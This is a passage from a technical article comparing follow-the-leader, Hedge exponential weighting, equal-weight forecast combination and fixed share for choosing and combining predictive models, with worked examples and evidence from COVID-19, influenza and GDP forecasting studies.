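The reply also doesn't help someone who wants to learn which model is true or which variables matter. Two regressions may predict a disease almost equally well while one attributes it to diet and the other to income. Cui and colleagues review evidence that confidence intervals calculated as if the analyst had chosen the model in advance contain the true value less often than they should. Significance tests also produce too many false positives. But Liu and Yang point out that uncertainty about the model may affect some estimates substantially and others hardly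 at all, so an analyst should check how much it affects the quantity of interest.

For inference, the analyst can report several models instead of one. To build a model confidence set, the analyst starts with all the candidates and tests whether their expected losses are equal. If the test rejects equality, the analyst removes the worst model and repeats the test on the rest. The final set contains the best model with a chosen probability, such as 95%. When data are few, the test has little power, so many poor models remain.

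Adrian, Soloff and Willett (2024), in *Stabilizing black-box model selection with the inflated argmax*, seek a weaker guarantee but make no assumptions about how the data arise. They repeat the selection on many random subsamples and keep every model whose share of the wins is close enough to the highest. They guarantee that removing one data point will rarely produce a set with no model in common with the original. With two models, about 100 data points, a very large number of half-sized subsamples and a tolerated failure rate of 10%, the method reports both models if they win 57% and 43% of the time, but only the leading model if the split is 60% to 40%. Picking only the most frequent winner would remain unstable near a tie, even after resampling.

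Finally, models with similar average losses can disagree about individual cases. *Evaluating Ensemble Methods for Algorithmic Stability Under Data Perturbations* (2026) distinguishes the stability of a classifier's numerical output from the stability of the label it selects. A change of leader is harmless if the old and new leaders make nearly the same predictions, but A and B do not. If they make yes-or-no predictions with independent errors, they disagree in 44% of cases. If a bank used them to approve loans, its error rate would be almost the same with either model, but the decisions for nearly half of its applicants would depend on which model was leading that month.

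## The case for weighting every model by its record

Hedge keeps every model in use and moves weight between them gradually, so a model with a narrow lead never gets all the weight. A model that falls behind by bad luck keeps part of its weight and can recover.

### The weight formula

The learner chooses a learning rate η above zero and gives each of the K models a weight of 1/K. Each round then has three steps:

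1. The learner uses the current weights, either to average the models' predictions or to draw one model at random.
2. The learner observes every model's loss.
3. The learner multiplies each model's weight by exp(−η × its loss in this round), then divides all the weights by their sum so that they again add up to 1.

After any number of rounds, the weight of model k is therefore

wₖ = exp(−ηLₖ) / Σⱼ exp(−ηLⱼ),

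where Lₖ is the model's cumulative loss so far. The table applies this formula to the first three days of the rain forecasts, with η = 1. The learner's loss is the weighted average of the three models' losses.

| Round | Weight of A | Weight of B | Weight of C | Learner's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.400 |
| 2 | 0.402 | 0.269 | 0.329 | 0.432 |
| 3 | 0.332 | 0.367 | 0.301 | 0.370 |
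| 4 | 0.322 | 0.356 | 0.322 | |

On the first day the models lost 0.2, 0.6 and 0.4, so the learner multiplies their weights by 0.819, 0.549 and 0.670. After rescaling, A's weight is 0.402. B overtakes A on the second day, but B's weight rises only to 0.367. Over the three days the learner loses 1.20, compared with 1.1 for B and 1.4 for a learner who follows the leader.

The starting weights need not be equal. Freund and Schapire describe them as a "prior" that can favour the models the learner expects to do best.

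### Between following the leader and equal weights

The learning rate η determines how much a lead matters. After two days the cumulative losses are 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9, so B leads by 0.1. Its weight is 0.337 if η is 0.1, 0.665 if η is 10, and above 0.9999 if η is 100. As η goes to infinity, the method becomes follow-the-leader, with all the weight on the leader or split equally among tied leaders. The weights all approach 1/K as η goes to zero.

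Ballarin and colleagues call Hedge a smoothed version of follow-the-leader. Follow-the-leader chooses the weights that minimise the weighted average of the cumulative losses, Σₖ wₖLₖ. Hedge's weights minimise

Σₖ wₖLₖ + (1/η) Σₖ wₖ ln wₖ.

The second sum is lowest when all the weights are equal, so it penalizes concentrating them, and a small η makes the penalty large.

Unlike follow-the-leader, Hedge with a fixed η depends on the units of the losses. Doubling every loss has the same effect on the weights as doubling η.

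### The match with Bayesian updating

Suppose each model gives a probability to every possible outcome, and its loss is the negative log-likelihood, −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the outcome that occurred. Then exp(−Lₖ) is the probability that model k gave to the whole record. De Rooij and colleagues point out that with η = 1, Hedge's weights are the models' posterior probabilities under Bayes's rule. If A gave rain a probability of 0.8, B gave it 0.4, and it rains, Hedge and Bayes's rule both double the odds on A relative to B.

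A learning rate η below 1 makes each observation count for less. With η = 0.1, ten observations change the odds as much as one observation of the same kind would under Bayes's rule.

Bayesian averaging and Hedge have different justifications. A Bayesian interprets each weight as the probability that the model is the true one. *Generalization Bounds for Averaged Classifiers* (Freund, Mansour and Schapire, 2004) objects that Bayesian averaging is optimal only if one of the candidate models generated the data, an assumption that "almost never holds in practice". Hedge's guarantee limits how much more the learner loses than the best candidate model, and it holds even if none of the models is true.

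### Deriving the guarantee

For losses between 0 and 1, Hedge's regret after T rounds can be kept to at most √(T ln K/2), whatever the losses are. De Rooij and colleagues prove this by comparing the learner's loss with a slightly smaller quantity, the mix loss. In a round where model k has weight wₖ and loss ℓₖ, the learner's loss is h = Σₖ wₖℓₖ and the mix loss is

m = −(1/η) ln Σₖ wₖ exp(−ηℓₖ).

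The difference h − m, called the mixability gap, is never negative because of Jensen's inequality. The proof bounds the total mix loss first, and then the gap.

1. **Add up the mix losses.** The sum inside the logarithm is the factor by which the total Σₖ exp(−ηLₖ) shrinks in that round. This total starts at K, because every cumulative loss starts at zero. Multiplying the factors for all T rounds gives the final total divided by K, so the mix losses add up to M = −(1/η) ln[(1/K) Σₖ exp(−ηLₖ)].
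2. **Compare M with the best model's loss, L\*.** The final total includes the best model's own term, exp(−ηL\*), and the other terms are positive. Dropping them gives M ≤ L\* + (ln K)/η.
3. **Bound the gap.** Hoeffding's lemma states that ln E[exp(−ηX)] ≤ −ηE[X] + η²/8 for any random quantity X between 0 and 1. Let X be the loss of a model drawn with the learner's weights. The lemma then gives h − m ≤ η/8 in every round, or at most ηT/8 in total.
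4. **Combine the two bounds.** The regret is at most (ln K)/η + ηT/8.
5. **Choose η.** The first term falls as η rises and the second grows. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, at η = √(8 ln K/T), where it is √(T ln K/2).

In the three-day example, the mix losses add up to 1.166. The learner's total loss is 0.037 higher, well below the maximum gap of 0.375 from the third step.

#### Why it holds for every sequence

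The proof makes no assumption about where the losses come from, so they can trend, depend on each other or come from an opponent who has seen the weights. It uses probability only in the third step, where the random draw follows the learner's own weights, which are known.

A more intuitive explanation is that the learner can lose heavily in a round only if models with much of the weight lose heavily, which shrinks the total Σₖ exp(−ηLₖ). The total can never fall below the best model's term, so an opponent who keeps causing the learner heavy losses must eventually cause the best model losses too.

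*Online Learning for Full and Partial Feedback* (Singla, 2022) turns this explanation into a short proof. Its bound of √(2T ln K) is twice as large, but the main step requires only that losses are not negative, so the method extends to bandit feedback, where the learner sees only the loss of the model it chose. The learner divides that loss by the probability with which it chose the model, and enters zero for every other model. These estimates are correct on average, and the expected regret is at most √(2TK ln K). For ten models and 1,000 rounds, this is about 215, compared with 68 from the same proof under full feedback.

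#### How large the guarantee is

For ten models and 50 rounds, the recommended η is about 0.61 and the regret is at most 7.6, or 0.15 per round. For 1,000 rounds, with η at 0.14, the regret is at most 34, or 0.034 per round. The gap-based bounds for follow-the-leader can be uninformative for thousands of rounds, so Hedge has a clear advantage when there is little data. But 0.15 per round is more than the difference between many competing models, so the guarantee doesn't imply that the learner has found the better ones.

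No other rule can have a much lower worst-case regret when there are many models and rounds, since de Rooij and colleagues note that Hedge's bound matches a known lower limit. But the learner can do better with advance knowledge. Freund and Schapire show that if the best model will lose at most L̃ in total, a suitable η keeps the regret to

√(2L̃ ln K) + ln K.

For ten models, 1,000 rounds and a best model that loses at most 20, this is about 12 instead of 34.

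Some loss functions remove the mixability gap. With negative log-likelihood and η = 1, the mix loss equals the loss of the weighted average of the probability forecasts. A learner who predicts with this average therefore has a regret of at most ln K, or 2.3 for ten models, regardless of the number of rounds. *Adaptive Bayesian Online Learning via Expert Aggregation* (2026) gives the general condition, called mixability, which requires that for any weights there is a single prediction whose loss never exceeds the mix loss. Squared error on a bounded range also meets this condition if η is small enough. A learner who draws one model at random loses this advantage.

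### Hedge on the alternating sequence

The alternating sequence that defeats follow-the-leader shows how much smoothing helps. In every round after the first, the leader starts half a unit ahead and then loses 1. With Hedge, the leader's weight at that point is 1/(1 + exp(−η/2)), and this is also the learner's loss. Each model loses an average of ½ per round, so the learner's excess loss per round is

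1/(1 + exp(−η/2)) − ½ = ½ tanh(η/4).

tanh x is close to x when x is small, and approaches 1 as x grows. The excess per round is therefore about η/8 when η is small, and approaches ½ as η grows and Hedge turns into follow-the-leader. The table compares the regret after 1,000 rounds, including the 0.25 from the first round, with the guarantee (ln K)/η + ηT/8.

| Learning rate | Regret | Guaranteed limit |
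|---|---|---|
| 0 (equal weights) | 0.25 | none |
| 0.01 | 1.5 | 70.6 |
| 0.0745 (recommended for 1,000 rounds) | 9.5 | 18.6 |
| 1 | 122.6 | 125.7 |
| Infinite (follow-the-leader) | 499.75 | none |

De Rooij and colleagues ran Hedge on this sequence and found the same pattern. Regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds for any fixed η above zero, but very slowly when η is low. The recommended rate keeps regret at about half the guaranteed limit. At η = 1 regret almost reaches its limit, so the η/8 per round allowed in the proof is close to the regret an unfavourable sequence can cause.

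Equal weights do best here only because the two models are almost equally good. If one model lost 0.4 per round and the other 0.6, equal weighting would have a regret of 100 after 1,000 rounds, while Hedge's regret at the recommended rate could not exceed 18.6.

### How far one round can move the weights

Each round multiplies every model's weight by a factor between exp(−η) and 1, then rescales the weights. The ratio between any two models' weights can therefore change by at most a factor of exp(η), and so can the ratio between any group's total weight and the rest. This limits the total weight that moves in one round to tanh(η/4), however many models there are. The limit is under 2% at η = 0.0745 and about 24% at η = 1. Follow-the-leader can move all the weight in one round, even if the new leader is only slightly ahead.

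At η = 0.0745, odds of 2 to 1 between two models take at least 19 rounds to reverse. Removing one round from the record changes the odds by a factor of at most exp(η), so no single round can determine which model the learner relies on.

Freund and colleagues proved a related result for classifiers that make yes-or-no predictions. They weight each classifier by exp(−η × its error rate), measuring the error rate on a fixed sample of m training examples. For each new case, they divide the total weight of the classifiers predicting "yes" by the total weight of those predicting "no", take the logarithm and divide it by η. Replacing one training example changes the result by at most 2/m, no matter how many classifiers there are. Their algorithm abstains when the two sides are nearly balanced, and its other predictions are unlikely to change with a new sample. The drawback is that their guarantee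 allows an error rate about twice that of the best classifier.

Differential privacy uses the same kind of limit to protect people's data. Changing one person's record can change the probability of any output by at most a fixed factor, usually written exp(ε). *Online Learning via the Differential Privacy Lens* (Abernethy, Jung and colleagues, 2017) describes the framework as "less about privacy and more about algorithmic stability" and uses it to derive regret bounds.

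Stability is useful only if the weights still respond to evidence. Equal weights are perfectly stable, but they don't change with the models' records. Hartline (2026) explains in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* that a small learning rate protects against adversarial noise but makes the learner slower to find good choices.

### Following a randomly perturbed leader

Follow-the-perturbed-leader achieves similar smoothing by adding random noise to the record, an approach that dates to Hannan's 1957 strategy. *Prediction with Expert Advice by Following the Perturbed Leader for General Weights*, by Hutter and Poland, analyses a version in which the learner draws a random number for each model from an exponential distribution with mean 1. The learner divides each number by a learning rate ε, subtracts the result from that model's cumulative loss and follows the model with the lowest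 adjusted total. A narrow lead then makes a model only slightly more likely to be chosen. Hutter and Poland prove that the learner's expected loss in each round is at most exp(ε) times that of an imaginary learner who sees the round's losses before choosing. With K equally favoured models, this imaginary learner loses at most (ln K)/ε more than the best model. At a fixed learning rate, the resulting guarantee is within a factor of √2 of those for Hedge-type methods.

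*Move from Perturbed scheme to exponential weighting average* (2015) shows for two models that drawing the noise from a different distribution, the Gumbel, gives exactly the same choice probabilities as Hedge. Statisticians use the Gumbel distribution for extremes such as a river's highest level in a year. *Online Linear Optimization via Smoothing* (Abernethy, Lee and colleagues, 2014) treats both approaches as ways to smooth follow-the-leader, either deterministically with a penalty or on average with random noise.

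### What caution costs on easy data

The main objection to Hedge is that a learning rate low enough for worst-case data leaves weight on poor models when the data are easy. Suppose one of ten models has no loss and the other nine each lose 1 in every round. Follow-the-leader has a regret of 0.9, all from the first round. Hedge tuned for 1,000 rounds has a regret of about 17, because the poor models lose their weight slowly. Tuned for a million rounds, it has a regret of about 537. Mourtada and Gaïffas prove that with a constant learning rate η tuned to the number of rounds T, the regret in this example grows in proportion to √(T ln K), as it does in the worst case.

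Follow-the-leader also does better on the altered version of the alternating sequence, in which B never loses the lead. Its regret stays at ½, while Hedge's after 1,000 rounds is about 10 at η = 0.0745 and about 75 at η = 1. Even in the rain example, Hedge with η = 1 loses 2.19 over all six days, slightly more than follow-the-leader's 2.10.

Defenders can reply that the extra loss has a known maximum and comes with protection against hostile data. In the example with one perfect model, the regret of 17 is half the guaranteed limit of 34. Accepting that loss is reasonable if there is reason to expect hostile data, but hard to justify if the source is stable. De Rooij and colleagues note that learning rates higher than the theory recommends often do better in practice. Some versions of Hedge therefore tune η automatically from the losses.

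### When the number of rounds is unknown

The recommended η depends on T, which a forecaster rarely knows in advance. With ten models, a forecaster who sets η for 50 rounds but continues for 1,000 has a guaranteed limit of about 80, compared with 34 if η had been set for 1,000. Setting η for 1,000 rounds but stopping after 50 gives a limit of about 18 instead of 7.6.

The learner can avoid choosing T by restarting Hedge in blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8 rounds and so on, with η set for the length of each block. This doubling trick keeps the regret of order √(T ln K), but every restart discards the record. It is better to lower η every round. With η = 2√((ln K)/t) in round t, Mourtada and Gaïffas report that regret is at most √(T ln K) at every T, or 48 for ten models after 1,000 rounds. The learner then has to calculate the weights from the cumulative losses each round, because multiplying the old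 weights by a single factor no longer works.

### Explaining a mixture

A mixture is harder to explain than a single model, especially when data are few. Suppose that after 50 rounds the leader is 2.5 units of loss ahead of each of nine rivals. At the recommended η of 0.61, each rival has about 22% of the leader's weight, and the nine together have about two thirds of the total. A central bank could publish the weights and the formula, and anyone with the record could check the calculation. But the forecast would come mostly from models that the bank considers inferior, and no single set of economic assumptions would explain it.

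If the learner draws one model at random, each forecast comes from a single model, but chance decides which one. With two equally weighted models, a learner that draws again every round also switches models half the time on average, although it can switch less often by keeping its previous draw in most rounds.

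## The case for equal weights

The main argument for giving every model the same weight is that weights learned from a short record add more error than they remove, because the record contains so little information about the models' quality. Equal weighting also lets a new model join the pool before it has a record. *Combining Forecasts* (Elliott and Liao, 2025) reports that Consensus Economics, a company that sells combined economic forecasts, uses simple averages.

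### The forecast combination puzzle

Economists came to the problem separately from computer scientists. In 1969, J. M. Bates and Clive Granger worked out how to combine several forecasts of the same quantity with the smallest expected squared error. They assumed that the forecasts were unbiased and that the weights added up to 1. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) gives their solution as

w = Σ⁻¹ι / (ι′Σ⁻¹ι),

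where Σ is the matrix of the variances and covariances of the forecast errors, and ι is a column of ones. A forecast gets more weight if its errors are small, and also if they differ from the errors of the other forecasts. Hedge ignores this second consideration, because it uses only each model's cumulative loss.

If the forecaster knows Σ, no fixed weights can do better than these. In practice, the forecaster has to estimate Σ from past errors. Elliott and Liao note that simple averages often did better than the estimated optimal weights even in Bates and Granger's own paper. Clemen's 1989 review of more than 200 studies found that simple averages often outperformed more complicated schemes. In 2004, Stock and Watson combined forecasts of output growth in seven countries. Their combinations could do well against single models, but *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) reports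 that the best weighting schemes often made little or no use of past data. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) credits Stock and Watson with naming this repeated finding the forecast combination puzzle.

### When an estimated weight is worse than one half

Smith and Wallis explained the puzzle in 2009 by the error in estimating the weights. An example with two unbiased forecasts shows how this works. Their errors have standard deviations of 1 and 1.2 and a correlation of 0.5, so the variances are 1 and 1.44 and the covariance is 0.6. If the better forecast gets weight w, the error variance of the combination is

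w² + 1.44(1 − w)² + 1.2w(1 − w).

This is lowest at w = 0.84/1.24, or about 0.68, where it equals 0.871. Equal weights give 0.910, and the better forecast alone gives 1.000. Equal weights therefore achieve about 70% of the possible improvement over the better forecast without using any data to choose the weights.

A weight that differs from the optimum by d adds 1.24d² to the error variance, where 1.24 is the variance of the difference between the two forecasts' errors. A weight of one half differs from the optimum by 0.18, which adds 0.039. If the forecaster estimates the weight by regression from n past forecasts, the squared error of the estimate averages about 0.871/(1.24n), so the expected addition is about 0.871/n. This is more than 0.039 when n is below roughly 22, so equal weights do better in samples smaller than that.

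| Past forecasts | Typical error of the estimated weight | Expected error variance, estimated weight | Error variance, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.27 | 0.958 | 0.910 |
| 20 | 0.19 | 0.915 | 0.910 |
| 50 | 0.12 | 0.888 | 0.910 |
| 100 | 0.08 | 0.880 | 0.910 |

Collecting 22 quarterly forecast observations takes five and a half years. The approximation also slightly favours the estimated weight. With normally distributed errors, the exact addition is 0.871/(n − 2), which moves the break-even point to about 24 observations.

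Estimating the weights adds more error as the number of forecasts grows. For m forecasts and T past observations, Elliott and Liao put the increase in error variance at (m − 1)/T of its optimal value, even under conditions that favour regression. With ten forecasts and forty quarters of data, the increase is 22.5%.

Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues (2016), in *The forecast combination puzzle*, also point out that the usual derivation treats the weights as fixed, although estimated weights vary with the data. They show that with estimated weights, the combination can be biased even if every forecast in it is unbiased, and its variance is larger than the fixed-weight formula implies.

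Smith and Wallis assumed that the optimal weight was exactly one half, which leaves nothing to gain from estimating it. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) cites growing evidence that the puzzle extends beyond this special case. In the example above, equal weights win in small samples even though the optimal weight is 0.68.

This argument is directed at estimated optimal weights and applies less to Hedge, which starts from equal weights, doesn't estimate correlations, and can move away from equality as slowly as the learner likes. But in the two-forecast example, Hedge moves all the weight to the forecast with the lower expected loss as the record grows, so the error variance approaches 1.000. Hedge's guarantee compares the learner with the best single model, and here the equal-weighted average is better than that model.

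### How much better the optimal weights could be

*Forecast combinations* (2022) notes that estimation error can explain the puzzle only if the possible gain from optimal weights is small. There is no gain when equal weights are themselves optimal, as they are if all the forecasts have the same error variance and every pair has the same correlation. Elliott and Liao describe a broader condition, which requires only that every row of the covariance matrix has the same sum. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) extends the symmetry argument to probability forecasts, and calls equal performance a plausible default when the forecaster is uncertain about expected performance.

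Elliott and Liao measured how large the gain is in practice using forecasts of US real GDP from the Survey of Professional Forecasters between 1968 and 2019. They found 6,648 groups of three forecasters who had all made predictions for the same 40 or more periods. Simple averaging beat the estimated optimal weights in about half of the groups when tested on data not used to estimate the weights. In most pairs of forecasters, the errors were similar in size and strongly correlated.

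Elliott and Liao then generated random correlation matrices with these features. They gave all the forecasts equal variances and excluded negative correlations and negative optimal weights. For the vast majority of matrices, knowing the optimal weights reduced the error by less than 5%. With seven forecasts and 100 past observations, estimating the weights adds about 6% to the error, which was more than the possible gain in nearly every case. With 200 observations it adds 3%, still more than the gain in 90% of cases.

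These results depend on the restrictions. In one set of simulations with seven forecasts and 100 observations, the mean squared error was 1.427 for equal weights and 1.495 for estimated ones. When the researchers allowed negative optimal weights, estimated weights did better, with an error of 1.398 compared with 1.469 for equal weights. A negative weight helps when a worse forecast can cancel an error it shares with a better one. In the two-forecast example, this would happen if the correlation were above 0.83.

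The same researchers also looked for the case in which averaging does worst while all the restrictions hold. The best policy is then to discard some of the forecasts and average the rest equally. The discarded forecasts are nearly copies of each other, so under equal weighting one opinion counts many times. To find the forecasts worth keeping, Elliott and Liao tried different subsets and chose the one whose average had the lowest past error. With 100 past observations, the mean squared errors were:

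| Pool of eight forecasts | Equal weights | Estimated weights | Average of the chosen subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best to keep only two | 1.735 | 1.614 | 1.530 |
| Best to keep seven | 1.156 | 1.230 | 1.214 |

Searching for a subset helps a lot when most of the forecasts are redundant, but it adds error when nearly all of them are useful. The first row also shows that the result of equal weighting depends on who assembled the pool, since a team that submits six versions of one model gets six times the influence of a team that submits one.

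### Forecasting COVID-19 and influenza

The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub combined weekly forecasts from many research teams for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. In *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths*, Ray, Brooks and colleagues (2022) tested whether the Hub should weight the teams by their past accuracy. The teams predicted cases and deaths in each state one to four weeks ahead. They expressed their uncertainty as quantiles, which are values that the outcome should stay below with stated probabilities. The weighted interval score measured the accuracy of these quantiles in units of cases or deaths, and lower scores were better.

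The untrained ensembles took the mean or median of all the forecasts at each quantile. The trained ensembles kept the ten models with the best scores over the previous 12 weeks and gave each a weight proportional to exp(−θ × its relative score). This is Hedge's formula applied to a 12-week record. Each week, the researchers set θ to the value that would have worked best over those 12 weeks.

They developed the methods on forecasts made up to April 2021, then tested them unchanged from May 2021 to March 2022. For training, they used only the data available when each forecast was due, because later corrections to the counts could change which models appeared best.

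During development, weighting by past performance improved forecasts of both cases and deaths. In the later test, the trained ensemble beat the equally weighted median on deaths in nearly every week, but did much worse on cases. Its average score for cases, where higher is worse, was about 2,005 higher than the equally weighted median's when it used a weighted mean and about 2,387 higher when it used a weighted median.

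Ray and colleagues attribute the difference to how steadily the models performed. Recent cases help predict deaths, and a few models used them well throughout. Cases had no comparable early signal. In July 2021, only one model predicted the rapid growth of the Delta wave, and it had the best score by a wide margin. It kept predicting growth as the wave receded, and within a few weeks it had the worst score. The trained ensemble raised that model's weight just as its forecasts deteriorated. The same happened with another model during the Omicron wave in January 2022.

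Limiting the weight any one model could receive reduced the damage. In a retrospective analysis, case forecasts were best with a limit of about 0.2 or 0.3. The Hub adopted the trained ensemble for deaths in November 2021 and added a limit of 0.3 in January 2022.

In a parallel test on European countries, the trained ensembles did worse than the equally weighted median for both cases and deaths. About half of the European models covered only a few countries, so selecting the ten best models left many countries with very few forecasts.

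Equal weighting also failed at times when the Hub used a mean. A software error or a spike in the reported data occasionally produced an absurd forecast, which could pull the mean far from the other predictions. The Hub switched to the median in July 2020 for this reason, so the case for equal weights in this setting is mainly a case for the median.

#### Three influenza seasons

In *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts*, Frutos, Hines and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison for influenza hospital admissions. They tested six trained ensembles, each using a mean or a median and a record of two, four or six weeks, with a weight limit of 0.3. The table gives their scores divided by that of the untrained median, so a value below 1 means training helped.

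| Season | National, best trained | National, worst trained | States, best trained | States, worst trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–23 | 0.97 | 3.59 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| 2023–24 | 0.91 | 1.11 | 0.94 | 1.03 |
| 2024–25 | 0.80 | 1.08 | 0.96 | 1.04 |

At least one trained ensemble beat the untrained median every time, but nobody could have known beforehand which one would. A forecaster who always used the previous season's best national ensemble would have done worse than the untrained median both times. The four-week median did best in 2022–23 but scored 1.11 the next season, and the six-week median did best in 2023–24 but scored 1.08 the next season.

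Training did better on the state forecasts, where the two-week median scored 0.87, 0.97 and 0.96, beating the untrained median in all three seasons. A likely reason is that dozens of states provide much more data each week for setting the weights than a single national total does.

Frutos and colleagues conclude that the untrained median may remain the better choice until one trained method wins more consistently. They also note that the participating models changed from year to year, so a trained ensemble had to build up a new record each season before anyone could use it.

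### A thousand models of US economic growth

The experiment by Ballarin and colleagues is strong evidence against equal weighting. They predicted quarterly US GDP growth one quarter ahead over 48 quarters, using 33 monthly and daily indicators. Each pool contained 1,000 echo state networks, which are neural networks with random, fixed internal connections. Only the final linear layer is fitted to the data. They fitted every network once, before the 48 quarters began.

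They tested four classes of network and formed four pools of models within each class. In one pool, the models differed only in their random connections. In the other three, they also differed in their memory, in the strength of the shrinkage applied to the final layer, or in both. Accuracy was measured by mean squared error, relative to the error from always predicting the average growth rate in the earlier data. The table shows results for the least and most varied pools in the best class, which used separate networks for monthly and daily indicators. AdaHedge is a version of Hedge that sets its own learning rate.

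| Method | Only random connections varied | Memory and shrinkage also varied |
|---|---|---|
| Follow-the-leader | 0.587 | 0.465 |
| AdaHedge | 0.590 | 0.484 |
| Equal weights | 0.730 | 0.832 |
| Median forecast | 0.737 | 0.967 |

In the most varied pool, equal weighting's error was almost 80% higher than follow-the-leader's. It was also higher than the error of a simple model that predicts growth from the previous quarter's growth (0.758). Equal weighting did worse than this simple model in 12 of the 16 pools.

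Follow-the-leader beat equal weighting in 14 of the 16 pools. The two exceptions were pools from weaker classes of network, in which the shrinkage varied but the memory did not. Equal weighting did better in those two, scoring 0.826 and 0.741 against 0.896 and 0.907 for follow-the-leader. AdaHedge scored 0.626 and 0.588, so the record contained useful information, and the mistake was to rely on the leader alone. AdaHedge beat equal weighting in all 16 pools.

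These 16 tests are not independent, because every pool predicted the same 48 quarters of one economy. A few unusual quarters can also have a large effect on the average squared error. When Ballarin and colleagues capped the losses to check for this, follow-the-leader and AdaHedge performed about as well as before.

Their theorems on follow-the-leader do not explain this success. With 1,000 models and a gap of 0.1, identifying the best model takes on the order of 690 rounds, far more than 48. But to beat an average, the learner only needs to find a model that is much better than most of the pool.

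### How unequal the models are

The professional forecasters in Elliott and Liao's data had similar accuracy, so unequal weights could improve little on equal ones. The networks in the GDP experiment varied widely in accuracy. In the most varied pools, the best had relative errors of around 0.4, while about a fifth were shrunk so strongly that their forecasts were close to zero.

A record too short to rank similar models can still be long enough to identify a bad one, as the two-forecast example shows. If the worse forecast's errors have a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1.2, the optimal weight on the better forecast is 1, and the error variance is 1.00 for the better forecast and 1.75 for equal weights. With normally distributed errors, an estimated weight then does better than equal weights from the fourth observation on, compared with about the 25th in the original example.

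The number of poor models matters too, especially if they err in the same direction. Averaging 1,000 forecasts largely cancels independent errors but not shared ones. Suppose growth is 3%, four fifths of the models predict it correctly, and the rest predict zero. The average is then 2.4%, however many models there are. This probably explains why equal weighting did worse in the best class when the pool became more varied, while follow-the-leader improved. A median protects well against a few absurd forecasts, as in the COVID-19 Hub, but less well against a large group of models with the same fault.

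Removing the worst models before averaging is a natural compromise. Ballarin and colleagues relate their result to Elliott and Liao's finding that large gains come from discarding some forecasts and averaging the others. Even without a track record, the forecaster can exclude some models, such as one whose forecasts barely respond to the data. With a short track record, it is safer to exclude only models that are far behind, because small differences may be due to luck.

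Differences in accuracy between models are useful for weighting them only if they last. The COVID-19 case models differed greatly in accuracy in any given week, but the best model at the start of a wave could be the worst near its peak. Equal weighting avoided favoring such a model too late, though it gave that model little influence in the weeks when it was accurate.

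## The case for tracking a best model that changes

Follow-the-leader and Hedge both use each model's whole record, so they respond slowly when a different model becomes the best. Suppose model A's cumulative loss is 100 units lower than model B's when B becomes the better model. Follow-the-leader stays with A until B has made up all 100 units. Hedge also gives A more weight than B until then, whatever the learning rate, because its weights depend only on cumulative losses. The delay is 100 rounds if B's loss is now 1 unit lower than A's per round, and 1,000 rounds if it is 0.1 lower.

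Low regret does not rule out this problem, because regret compares the learner with a single model used throughout. For example, if A loses 0 and B loses 1 in each of the first 100 rounds, and the losses are swapped for the next 100, each model loses 100 in total. Follow-the-leader and Hedge with η = 0.5 both lose about 100.5, so their regret is about 0.5. A learner who switched from A to B after round 100 would have lost nothing, so both methods have a tracking regret of about 100.5 when the benchmark may change models once.

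### Fixed share

Herbster and Warmuth (1998), in *Tracking the Best Expert*, shortened the delay with a small addition to Hedge. Their method, fixed share, starts with equal weights and has three steps in each round:

1. The learner acts on the current weights, as in Hedge.
2. In the loss update, the learner multiplies each model's weight by exp(−η × its loss) and rescales the weights, also as in Hedge.
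3. In the share update, the learner takes a fraction α of each model's weight and divides it equally among the other K − 1 models.

If vₖ is the weight of model k after the loss update, its weight in the next round is

(1 − α)vₖ + α(1 − vₖ)/(K − 1).

For small α, no model's weight can fall below α/(K − 1), so a model that has done badly for a thousand rounds can regain a large weight after a short run of good results. Under Hedge, its weight could be too small to recover in time.

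*Combining Expert Advice Efficiently* (2008) describes a variant in which the learner spreads the shared weight over all K models, including the one it came from. In this version, fixed share ranges from Hedge at α = 0, which uses the whole record, to equal weights in every round at α = 1, which ignores it.

### Recovery after a change

Suppose there are two models, A and B, η is 0.5, α is 0.01, and the better model's loss is 1 unit lower in every round. While A is better, each loss update multiplies B's weight relative to A's by exp(−0.5), or about 0.61, and each share update returns some weight to B. The two effects balance when B has about 2.5% of the weight. The learner then loses about 0.025 more per round than A, and this extra loss continues as long as A stays better.

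When B becomes the better model, its weight grows quickly:

| Rounds since the change | Weight of B |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5% |
| 1 | 5.0% |
| 2 | 8.8% |
| 3 | 14.4% |
| 4 | 22.3% |
| 5 | 32.5% |
| 6 | 44.4% |
| 7 | 56.7% |
| 10 | 84.1% |

Under fixed share, B's weight overtakes A's about 7 rounds after the change. If A had been better for 100 rounds before the change, Hedge would need another 100 rounds to give the two models equal weight. Over the 200-round example, fixed share loses about 13, compared with 100.5 for Hedge. Of fixed share's loss, about 5 comes from the permanent loss of 0.025 per round, 1.5 from the first few rounds, when the learner has no record of the models' performance, and 6.8 from the change itself.

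A larger α shortens the recovery but leaves more weight on the worse model in quiet periods. The table uses the same two models and η. Its last two columns give the learner's extra loss over 1,000 rounds, compared with always using the currently better model.

| α | Lasting weight of the worse model | Rounds to regain half the weight | Extra loss with no change | Extra loss with ten evenly spaced changes |
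|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.25% | 12 | 4 | 119 |
| 0.01 | 2.5% | 7 | 27 | 94 |
| 0.1 | 21% | 3 | 213 | 232 |

With ten changes, the middle value does best. With fifty changes, the extra loss would be roughly 310 for α = 0.1 and 360 for α = 0.01. Hedge would lose less than 2 if nothing changed.

The same trade-off arises under bandit feedback, where the learner sees only the results of the moves it made. Pasteris, Savani and Turocy (2026), in *Tracking the Best Strategy in an Extensive-Form Game*, add the share update to a bandit algorithm for games with several moves. Apart from logarithmic factors, their regret bound is proportional to 1/ρ + ρ(m + 1), where m is the number of times the best strategy changes and ρ is a parameter the learner chooses in advance. Setting ρ to 1 suits a game in which the best strategy never changes. If it changes 99 times, lowering ρ from 1 to 0.1 reduces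 this sum from 101 to 20.

### A prior over sequences of models

Fixed share is equivalent to running Hedge on sequences of models instead of single models. A sequence specifies which model to use in each round, such as A for 100 rounds and then B. With K models and T rounds, there are K^T sequences, far too many to weight one by one.

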